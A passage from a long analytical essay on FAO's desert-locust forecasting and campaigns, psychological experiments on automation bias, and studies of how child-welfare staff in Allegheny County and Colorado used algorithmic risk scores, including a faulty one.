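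That calculation is a little optimistic, because some warnings are not followed by an upsurge. If only one such warning in ten led to an upsurge on this scale, donors who answered all ten would spend $30 million. To break even, that spending would need about a one-in-eight chance of preventing the upsurge. That still seems a reasonable bet, particularly since the calculation leaves out the crops and pasture the locusts destroyed.

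This was not clearly algorithm aversion, because the donors who spoke to the evaluators considered FAO's forecasts objective and of high quality, and the forecasts were partly based on a person's judgement. Some donors said the information about locusts did not stand out from information about other emergencies in the region, especially the humanitarian crisis in Yemen. Several were surprised by the size and urgency of the January appeal, although FAO had discussed the threat with them as recently as 10 December.

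Some donors thought FAO should have pressed them harder in the second half of 2019. But most interviewees, both at FAO and among donors, doubted that a global appeal could have succeeded more than two or three weeks earlier, because few donors or journalists were paying attention before mid-December. The evaluators point out that donors find it hard to justify spending money on the basis of a forecast before anyone has observed a crisis. A trigger agreed in advance, as in Malawi's insurance, would have removed the need to persuade them. A fund already holding $3 million would also have removed that need, without tying the decision to a single model.

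### Field reports during the upsurge

By early 2020 FAO had money but needed many more field reports. It had designed eLocust3 for trained locust officers. It now added a GPS handset for government teams, and a smartphone app and web form that charities and the public could also use.

The first evaluation report found that wider use of eLocust3 had improved FAO's forecasts, but only when trained staff provided good data. The GPS handsets worked well, though FAO took time to distribute them. The app and web form produced only basic information, which took a lot of work to verify and clean. Some people sent photographs of locusts without a location, density or habitat description, and others reported different pests. Some interviewees wondered whether the app and form had hindered more than they had helped.

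The second report was more favourable. It says that Kenya had more than 3,000 scouts trained on the handset and the app, and that the two tools helped shorten response times in Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. Training probably explains much of the difference, since scouts who have learned what to record can use the same app far better than passers-by.

Neither report measured what share of the submissions was wrong. The first relied mainly on 52 remote interviews, while the second drew on information from 488 people and on visits to control sites. FAO's evaluation office produced both reports, though it published plenty of criticism of FAO.

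### Delays in checking reports

Each country is supposed to validate its own reports. Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, South Sudan and Uganda lacked the capacity, so FAO's staff in Rome took over. Some FAO country offices, "but by no means all", told the evaluators that this caused delays and that control teams could not always use the data to direct their operations. FAO had given one of Ethiopia's officers 11 months of training in locust information shortly before the upsurge, but he resigned when he got home.

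A delay matters more once the locusts can fly. Hoppers travel on foot, so a crew with a two-day-old report will probably still find them nearby. A swarm can fly 100 kilometres in a day, so after two days it could be anywhere within 200 kilometres, an area of about 125,000 square kilometres. But if nobody checks the report, an aircraft may take off because somebody photographed the wrong insect.

Local teams worked around the delay by sharing sightings in WhatsApp groups, and pilots passed information directly to each other. Kenya also adopted EarthRanger, a mapping system that shows reports and aircraft positions in real time. By the second evaluation report, control teams in Kenya were receiving data from Rome twice a day, and teams in Somaliland were getting daily updates good enough to use in the field. The delay was a serious problem in some places for part of the upsurge, but central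 checking did not have to cause it.

Agencies don't have to check every report equally thoroughly before acting. A crew could act immediately on a trained officer's report with GPS coordinates, while staff in Rome checked it later for use in forecasting. If a stranger sent a photograph, the crew could wait until somebody had phoned to ask where the insects were.

### Spraying and its results

FAO reports that crews treated about 1.2 million hectares in Ethiopia, 250,000 in Somalia and 210,000 in Sudan by May 2021. In Kenya they treated 161,071 hectares of pasture and dealt with more than 80% of the roughly 200 swarms observed in 2020. These figures measure effort better than success, because an area sprayed twice for the same locusts could be counted twice. Crews in Kenya had to spray many targets again because the first treatment had worked poorly, and evaluators raised particular concerns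 about the pesticide deltamethrin.

Some government-contracted aircraft and some belonging to a regional locust organization lacked suitable spraying equipment. On others, faulty data logging made it hard to record where the pesticide had gone and how much had been used, which also makes the results harder to check. In southern Ethiopia, spraying with chlorpyrifos killed a large colony of bees and forced farmers to give up beekeeping.

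The evaluators attribute late or weak treatments to problems with pesticides, aircraft, procurement, training and access. They do not blame a forecasting model for sending crews to the wrong places. They also conclude that control operations reduced the size of the swarms, which is plausible given the scale of the spraying. FAO's estimate that the campaign saved cereals worth $933 million is less certain, because it depends on how much the locusts would have eaten if nobody had sprayed them.

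### The 2025–26 outbreak in north-west Africa

The next serious outbreak developed in Mauritania, Western Sahara and Morocco. In December 2025, surveys found many groups of adults and small swarms in Mauritania, while hoppers in Western Sahara were growing wings. FAO's *Low temperatures slowed the Western outbreak* (2026) reports that crews treated 81,654 hectares that month, up from 33,273 in November.

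FAO issued six-week forecasts and longer outlooks based on predicted rainfall. Comparing them with later surveys gives a rough idea of how accurate they were.

| Forecast issued in 2026 | What FAO expected | What surveys later found |
|---|---|---|
| January | Small swarms might fly north from Mauritania to Morocco, and some might reach Algeria | In February adult groups moved north through Western Sahara and Morocco, and some reached Algeria and the Canary Islands |
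| Early in the year, from rainfall | Rain expected in February might lead to a lot of breeding that spring in Morocco and Algeria, and perhaps some in Libya and Tunisia | In April hoppers appeared at many sites in Morocco, while a few adult groups were breeding in Algeria |
| June | Most adults would leave Morocco for Algeria or Mauritania in June and July | In August there were no reports of locusts in Morocco, a few adult groups in Algeria and scattered adults in Mauritania |
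| June and July, from rainfall | The risk of outbreaks would rise from September | There was no spraying in September, but groups formed in Mauritania in October |

The forecasts for winter and spring were broadly right about the direction of movement and about breeding in Morocco. The later forecasts are harder to judge, because successful control can make an accurate forecast look like a false alarm. FAO's *Latest updates of the locust situation* (2026), a series of short briefs, reports that crews treated 88,501 hectares in June, the most in any month of the outbreak for which the briefs give a figure. The treatment must have killed many of the locusts that FAO had expected to fly south.

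The wording also makes the forecasts hard to score. FAO often writes that something "may" or "could" happen without giving a probability, so almost any outcome fits the forecast. The National Weather Service's newer outlooks for the Red River are easier to check because they give the chance of exceeding each water level. Locust forecasters have no equivalent of a river gauge, but they could attach a probability to a statement such as "hopper bands will form in northern Mali by mid-December".

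The briefs give the area treated but not the area surveyed, so readers can't tell whether "no locusts were reported" follows a thorough search or hardly any search. FAO's 2022 evaluation report recommended continuing surveys in the Horn of Africa and Yemen during quiet periods, partly because forecasts there depend on them.

In February 2026, people disagreed about how serious the locust situation in northwest Africa was. *Las langostas del desierto avanzan en el noroeste de África*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, describes videos of large concentrations of locusts, some of them in towns in Western Sahara and southern Morocco. A Moroccan official said the situation was completely under control. Mostafa Benramel, a Moroccan locust specialist, said that nobody had confirmed any swarms and that the videos showed local activity, not a mass invasion. FAO had reported small swarms in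 Western Sahara in December and said in early February that small swarms had decreased, so the accounts may differ partly because they refer to different weeks. A dated survey report that gives locust density would be better evidence than a video or an official's assurance.

EFE reported that Morocco treated 39,042 of the 47,358 hectares sprayed in the region in January, Mauritania 7,161 and Senegal 1,155. The monthly total fell to 34,564 hectares in February, according to FAO's *Desert locust Bulletin (February 2026 and Forecast to mid-April 2026)* (2026), and to 25,137 in March. It rose again when the spring hoppers appeared. Yabiladi's *FAO warns of desert locust swarms in Morocco* (2026) reports that Morocco alone treated 87,363 hectares in June, including 33,500 from the air.

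The total then dropped to 2,565 hectares in July, 100 in August and none in September. From November 2025 to October 2026 crews treated about 394,000 hectares, roughly a third of the area treated in Ethiopia alone during the earlier upsurge. The North Africa Post credits Morocco's surveys and spraying with a key role in keeping the outbreak from getting worse. They probably helped, but migration out of Morocco and the end of the spring breeding season would also have reduced locust numbers there.

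In October adults and hoppers formed groups in Mauritania, and crews treated 80 hectares. In its brief of 6 November, FAO expected breeding to continue there and warned that outbreaks could develop in Mauritania, northern Mali, Niger, Western Sahara and southern Algeria. In October it had also predicted that spring 2027 might be wetter than normal in Morocco, Algeria and Mauritania, though it said the signal for north-west Africa needed further confirmation. At the end of November the Moroccan news site Hespress, citing FAO data, reported light to moderate rain in scattered parts of the country (*الأمطار تحفز تكاثر الجراد في المغرب*, "Rain stimulates locust breeding in Morocco", 2026). Survey teams could use the rainfall reports to decide where to look, but would still have to check whether locusts were there.

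## Experiments on automation bias, from simulated flight to civil servants

Psychologists usually study automation bias by giving people a computer aid that is occasionally wrong, along with other information that would reveal its mistakes. In an experiment published in 1999, students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong recommendations, although reliable instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Two decades later, researchers who tested Dutch citizens and civil servants found no special deference to an algorithm. One likely reason is that the students had to look for the contrary evidence while doing something else, whereas the Dutch participants were shown it in a table.

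### The 1999 flight experiment

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with a computer aid become less watchful than people without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises their results. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, a report to NASA whose figures match those in the article.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their aircraft. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events across the eight flights, about one every 40 seconds. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds.

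Half of the students also had a computer aid that displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could make mistakes. The aid failed to announce six events, which gave each student six chances to make an omission error. Six other times, it recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted, which gave each student six chances to make a commission error.

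Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. The aided group also followed 65% of the aid's wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
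|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right response | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Recommended a wrong response | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other rows from the total. On the events where the aid stayed silent, any button press counted as correct.)

Students using the aid gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was silent or wrong. If the mistakes that came from the aid's failures were twice as serious as ordinary ones, the students would have been better off without it. The aid would also have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five, instead of 12 in 100, assuming the students still relied on it just as much.

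Professional pilots made similar mistakes in simulators. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, but they said on a questionnaire afterwards the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In another simulation, 75% of crews with an automated checklist shut down an engine on its wrong advice, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist.

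Pilots' own accounts of such decisions are not very reliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present. If an agency asks its officers whether they checked the map against other evidence, they may answer honestly but incorrectly.

### Why people follow wrong recommendations

Skitka and her colleagues proposed several explanations. People avoid mental effort, and accepting a message takes less effort than checking a gauge. People also make less effort in groups, for instance clapping more quietly than they do alone, and they may treat the computer as a group member who shares responsibility. Or they may see it as an authority that knows more than they do.

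Another explanation is that an operator with other work to do gains little from watching a system that is nearly always right, and may gradually stop. In a 2010 review summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both this complacency and automation bias to too much trust that the system is working properly.

The flight experiment gives these explanations mixed support. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong recommendations, and so did those who thought it made them more accurate (both correlations were around 0.6). But they answered these questions after the flights, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done. Excessive trust in the aid's general reliability can't be the full explanation, because on average the students thought its recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true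 figure was 94%. The aid also didn't clearly free their attention for other work, because they were not significantly better at keeping the target aligned.

Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people make commission errors because they overlook contrary evidence or because they discount it. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in the distance to the airport. On average, the students had no preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar scenario about a car, had no preference on average either. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check the other evidence.

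In the aircraft scenario, the averages include one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer and another who leaned towards the gauges. Closed-minded students were somewhat more likely to favour the computer, but this may be a fluke, because it was the only significant correlation Skitka found after testing many personality traits.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, a team in Berlin, had participants supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds, so the task recorded what people looked at. Verifying a diagnosis usually took two to four readings, which let the researchers tell who had checked it properly. In earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21%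 and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it fully.

A few people did check everything and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of them consciously discounted the contrary readings, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. An audit trail would not reveal the second kind of error, because it would show that the officer had opened the scout's report but not whether the officer had taken it in.

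The evidence is less clear on whether more specific advice makes people more likely to follow it blindly. Pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft made worse decisions with a wrong aid than with none, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was. But in a study of 56 engineering students, Manzey and colleagues found automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed the fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair as well. So an agency can't assume that relabelling a locust map from "spray here" to "possible infestation" would make officers check more.

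### Training, colleagues and other remedies

Skitka's report includes a test of several remedies at once. Forty-eight students flew alone and another 96 flew in pairs. Some were told they could check the aid's recommendations, and others were told they must. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. In addition, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

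Only teaching people about the errors helped. Crews taught about them still followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 wrong recommendations (43%), compared with 3.8 for crews told they could check and 3.3 for crews told they must. The word "Verify" made no significant difference, and neither did a second person. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, much as real colleagues have their own work to do. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same results for training and for pairs in a journal article.

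None of these measures reduced omission errors. A likely reason is that a recommendation on the screen prompts people to check it, but nothing prompts them when the aid misses an event. To catch those events, they have to keep monitoring everything themselves, which the aid was supposed to make unnecessary.

Seeing the aid fail seems to be useful training. In the earlier life-support studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to accept its diagnosis without proper checks. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than good experiences did. Instructors could therefore include a few deliberate failures in training, but too many could lead people to stop using a good system, as operators do after repeated false alarms.

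Holding people accountable for their decisions has a less certain effect. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway, and a manager can impose accountability much more easily than create that feeling.

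Jovchevski and colleagues recommend building "friction" into decision-support systems, with prompts that make users reflect and reasons to doubt a particular recommendation. The failure of the word "Verify" suggests that a prompt's content matters. A message saying that a scout found bare sand at the site yesterday would probably be more effective than a standing reminder to check.

Most of these remedies are meant to change the user. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also consider technical design and the organization. An agency can, for example, give each officer fewer sites to assess in a day, which may improve checking more than another training course would.

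### Algorithms and human experts in the Netherlands

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments to test whether people follow a computer's advice more readily than a human expert's. They gave participants the same advice and varied its stated source. They based the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good record.

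Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The researchers never gave the lowest score to the teacher with the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to follow the score or the assessment. The table below shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

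| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants in every group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Neither group of citizens was significantly more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. The combined rates for the two groups were 11.1% for the algorithm and 10.5% for the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc estimate that a sample of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points, so a smaller effect remains possible. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

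Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that pilots and doctors defer to automation because they have long experience of systems that work, which their own participants lacked. They think deference could grow as officials get used to AI. Another possible explanation is that the task placed the written assessments next to the scores, so nobody could fail to check. Skitka's students also showed no overall preference for the computer when she put both sources in front of them. The Dutch experiments therefore provide good evidence that people don't generally discount contrary information in favour of an algorithm, but little evidence about whether busy officials would look for it.

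The comparison with consultants also makes the test narrow. A board member who accepted every score without thinking, whatever its source, would show no automation bias by this measure but would still over-rely on predictions. Few people did this.

The opposite error, rejecting a score that deserved trust, may have been more common. A score that is right 95% of the time is a strong reason to keep or dismiss a teacher, and participants had no figure for the personnel officer's accuracy. Statistical rules often beat expert judgement, so some participants were perhaps too quick to reject the score. But the teachers were fictional, so we can't check which choice was right. Participants may also have reasonably doubted a claim of 95% accuracy in something as hard to measure as good teaching.

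### Selective adherence and the childcare benefits scandal

People may follow algorithms when the advice fits a stereotype, even if they don't defer to them in general. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. To test it, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent in the March 2020 experiment, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

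This evidence is suggestive but weak. If the name had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, or about 4% of the time in the direction the researchers had predicted. Most of the difference also came from the group with consultants' advice, where the share rose from 6.2% to 12.9%, compared with a rise from 10.6% to 11.6% in the algorithm group. The two increases do not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that the algorithm reduced the bias, but the evidence that people treat algorithms this way is weak.

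Studies of American courts give the idea more support. In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. According to Stevenson's 2018 study, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise, judges released more defendants at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override low-risk scores for black defendants than for white ones. Members of the public who made similar judgements in experiments by Green and Chen relied more on a score when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

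Before Alon-Barkat and Busuioc could repeat their experiment with civil servants, a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the Dutch government. The tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select applications for closer scrutiny, with nationality as one of the criteria. Employees reviewed the selected cases by hand, but the tax authority still wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. It demanded repayments that could reach tens of thousands of euros. The data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

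The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the civil servants took part in the experiment in February. Among those of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the low score for the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% for the one with a Dutch name, the reverse of the earlier result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to the faults of algorithms. About a third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that was not statistically significant.

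The explanation is plausible, but no civil servants took the test before the scandal, so there is nothing to compare their answers with. Officials answering a survey from a panel linked to the government may also have wanted to look unprejudiced. Even if the scandal changed their judgement, the change may not have lasted.

### How well people and AI do together

The flight experiment also showed that students with the aid did little better than the aid alone. The aid was right on 88 events out of 100, and the students averaged 88.7. Someone who followed the aid except when the instruments showed otherwise could have got nearly all of them right.

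Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This comparison is a stricter test than whether AI helps its users, and the aided students would have only just passed it. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to do worse than the better of the two when the AI alone outperformed the people, and better than both when the people alone outperformed the AI. Explaining the AI's advice made no clear difference.

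In their 2026 article, Jovchevski and colleagues still describe automation bias as a robust and recurrent risk, though they acknowledge that algorithm aversion exists too. They cite a 2023 experiment in which wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were the most likely to follow the suggestions. In one study of pilots, however, the experienced ones made more omission errors than the inexperienced ones. Doctors show automation bias even when they have only one task.

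### From instruments to forecasts

In the flight experiment, students could find the right answer at any moment by looking at an instrument. Some agency decisions can also be checked. A locust officer can send a scout to a marked site, and the forecasters at Grand Forks could compare their rating curve with the measured height of the river. The experiments suggest that busy people will often skip these checks and that reminders will do little. People will be especially likely to miss problems where the model has raised no alert. Routine surveys of unmarked places are more dependable than asking officers to stay vigilant, and would also fill gaps in the locust records.

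The experiments are a poorer guide to forecasts such as the 1997 flood outlook, which nobody could check against a gauge when it came out. For the students, obeying the instruments was clearly right. The evidence against a forecast is usually uncertain too, so it's less clear whether people should depart from it. Researchers need many forecasts and their outcomes to find out whether people rely on forecasts too much. The Dutch experiments are more like forecasting, because a teacher's future performance is also unknown. But records of real overrides by child-welfare staff and inspectors are better evidence than choices about fictional teachers.

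People also have fewer chances to learn from a real forecast's mistakes than the students had in the experiment. The students responded to 100 events in little more than an hour, whereas a city official who relies on spring flood outlooks might see one serious miss in a career.

Officials who cannot learn a forecast's reliability from experience need to see its record of past accuracy. Skitka's scenarios are somewhat encouraging, since students who knew how reliable each source was generally followed the better one. However, the students were given exact percentages and made hypothetical choices, not decisions in a real emergency such as a flood.

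## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: what staff did when scores were wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving staff at its child-abuse hotline a computer-generated risk score to help them decide which families to investigate. Until February 2019, a software fault made many of the scores wrong, usually too low. The staff did not know about the fault, but they investigated high-risk families about equally often whether or not the tool had understated the risk. This is some of the best field evidence that people can make up for a tool's mistakes, although a miscalculated score is easier to catch than a correctly calculated forecast that turns out wrong.

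### The score and the supervisor's approval

When somebody reports a family, a call screener takes down the allegation and can look up records on everyone involved, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. The screener sees the score only after entering the details of the report, and then recommends an investigation, a visit to find out whether one is needed, or no further action. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that a call and its paperwork take 25 to 35 minutes on average.

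The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines two models trained on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other the chance that somebody will report the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with 20 for the highest risk. It shows the screener only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report. This raises the scores that screeners see, which averaged about 13.

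A placement score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in" flag. This makes an investigation the default, but staff can decide against one if a supervisor approves. A high score for a repeat report does not trigger the flag, so if a family scored 16 for placement and 19 for a repeat report, staff would see a score of 19 but no flag. Most families are not flagged, and for them the score is one piece of evidence among several.

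### A fault that removed two-thirds of the flags

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the models with information during a call. They often returned zero for inputs that should have had another value, so a parent with several earlier investigations could be scored as if there had been none. This error could affect only families who had something on record, which helps explain why most of the wrong scores were too low.

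*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff saw with scores recalculated later from corrected inputs. The same researchers published a fuller analysis under the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), covering 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The score on screen matched the recalculated one in 22% of reports, was too low in 53% and was too high in 24%. Most errors were small, and the researchers say only 10% of cases were off by more than 5 points.

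Small errors could still have a large effect near the threshold, because a family whose placement score fell from 18 to 17 lost its flag. The totals below are from the researchers' counts.

| Recalculated placement score | Flag shown | No flag shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Below 18 | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |

The fault removed the flag from 69% of the families who should have had one, and it wrongly flagged only 41 families. The county's records therefore provide a good test of whether staff overlook families when a flag is missing (omission errors), but a poor test of whether they act on wrong flags (commission errors).

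The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard because some inputs had changed for ordinary reasons since the call, such as investigators identifying a different adult as the likely abuser. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores.

### How often staff followed wrong scores

Staff did take the tool into account. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the families whose recalculated score would have earned a flag, and afterwards 71%, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. The overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could.

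Staff did not follow the scores blindly. If they had, they would have investigated families shown the same score at the same rate, whether the score was right or wrong. But among families shown a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. The results suggest that these were good choices, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores in that range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

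Staff also investigated about the same share of families who should have had a flag, whatever score they saw. This held even when the placement score on screen was more than 12 points too low.

Staff investigated 66% of all flagged families and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the lower figure as a sign that staff were more willing to override a flag when it was wrong. But if the 57% is based on about 41 families, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 72%, so the gap between the two figures may be due to chance.

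In the 2022 analysis, Fogliato and colleagues used a different comparison and got a result that suggests the opposite. They compared how staff treated wrongly flagged families and similar unflagged families, adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the screener. Wrongly flagged families had about 2.4 times the odds of being investigated. The p-value was 0.02, which missed the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01 but would have met the more common 0.05. Among investigated families, those wrongly flagged were also less likely than similar families to receive services or have an earlier case reopened. The researchers conclude that the flag may have caused some automation bias, which seems a better reading than the one they gave in 2020.

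These rates are not directly comparable to the 65% of wrong recommendations that students followed in the flight experiment, because some wrongly flagged families still needed an investigation based on what the caller had reported. A wrong engine warning never justifies the recommended action.

### What the staff had besides the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that screeners still had access to the call and to the county's database, which correctly stored the information the model had miscalculated. A screener who read that a family had been investigated three times did not need the model to count the investigations. This evidence was much like the professor's broken leg, which justified overriding the equation because anyone could verify it. The locust officer who has dismissed the scouts has no similar evidence to consult.

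The screeners also had more time than the students in the flight simulator. They had usually heard and written down the allegation before the score appeared, so they could form their own view first. Nobody has tested how much each of these conditions contributed.

The tool showed scores without explanations. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have noticed a zero that contradicted the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that such a list might also have done harm if screeners had trusted it and stopped opening the records.

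Staff investigated more of the highest-risk families after the tool arrived, even though most of these families had lost their flags. This was partly because most of them still had fairly high scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool drew staff's attention to family history in general. If so, it changed how staff read the records as well as giving them information about each family.

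The fault was probably not random, which complicates the comparison. At the same recalculated score, families whose risk the tool had understated were more likely to need services than families whose score was right. They seem to have been in more danger than the corrected score indicated. Staff may have been responding to signs of that danger in the call or the records without suspecting that the score was too low. The result for the children is the same either way, but the comparison doesn't establish that staff can recognise a faulty score.

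The research also does not show that staff can improve on a tool that works. It treats the recalculated score as correct, so it tests whether people notice when information is missing from a calculation. It does not test whether they can tell that a properly calculated score of 19 is wrong about a particular family, which is much harder. Even a perfect score would have predicted placements and repeat reports rather than abuse itself, and those outcomes depend partly on decisions by officials and neighbours.

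### Experienced and newer staff

Screeners who had worked without the tool might catch more of its mistakes because they had practice interpreting the raw records. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with data on 76 screeners and 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven of the screeners were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. Sixteen were regular staff who had started later, and the other 49 were temporary.

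Newer staff followed the scores more closely than senior staff did. Senior staff recommended investigation more often at every score, although all three groups of staff handled families with similar scores on average. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior staff were better at making up for the errors in the scores.

With only 11 senior screeners, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced staff, which could explain some of the extra investigations. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of which children were being harmed, so they could not say whether the newer or the senior staff made better decisions. They recommend that agencies preserve the knowledge of people who have done the job without an algorithm. The advice is sensible, but it is based on a difference in behaviour, and nobody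 has shown that the senior staff's behaviour was better.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Staff judgement also kept the gap in investigation rates between Black children and others from widening. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others, a gap of 9 percentage points, the same as before the tool. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated the reports with the highest scores on screen, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

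GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by researchers who studied the county's overrides, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and who considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant. Using records this way may well reduce racial disparities, since the criminal records of Black and white parents differ for reasons other than how they treat their children. It could also discard information that predicts harm, and a smaller racial gap alone doesn't show which effect was larger.

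### Randomised trials of showing staff a score

The Allegheny studies compare cases that may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) avoided this problem with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. For the others, the team saw no score. The trial followed 4,681 children.

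The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection, but none about the current allegation. The county used examples to teach staff why the score could not settle a case. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and therefore a low score. Staff should not investigate a family with a long history if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

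Grimon and Mills measured the results in statewide hospital records. Children whose families had been assigned to the score group had 21% fewer hospital visits involving an injury, or 0.03 fewer per child from an average of 0.17. An index combining six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, about a ninth of the difference between children the authorities later removed from home and those they did not.

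These results are encouraging but statistically fragile, with p-values of 0.068 for injuries and 0.046 for the index. The researchers had chosen the index's six components in advance, but not how to combine them. All six moved in the right direction, and the result held up under several other ways of combining them. However, Grimon and Mills detected no clear change in how often people reported the children again.

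When the teams had the score, they did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards families with high scores. So the benefit must have come from choosing differently among families with similar scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for what had changed. The teams' discussion notes give this some support.

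It makes sense that staff did not simply work down the list, because 30% of the children with the highest score had already been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. Staff seem to have considered where a visit would help, as the officer with sites A to D needed to do for each flight.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. The score did change decisions about the families with the highest predicted risk, who received more services and more foster-care placements. Little changed for other families. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though this may be partly because children in foster care no longer lived with the reported adults.

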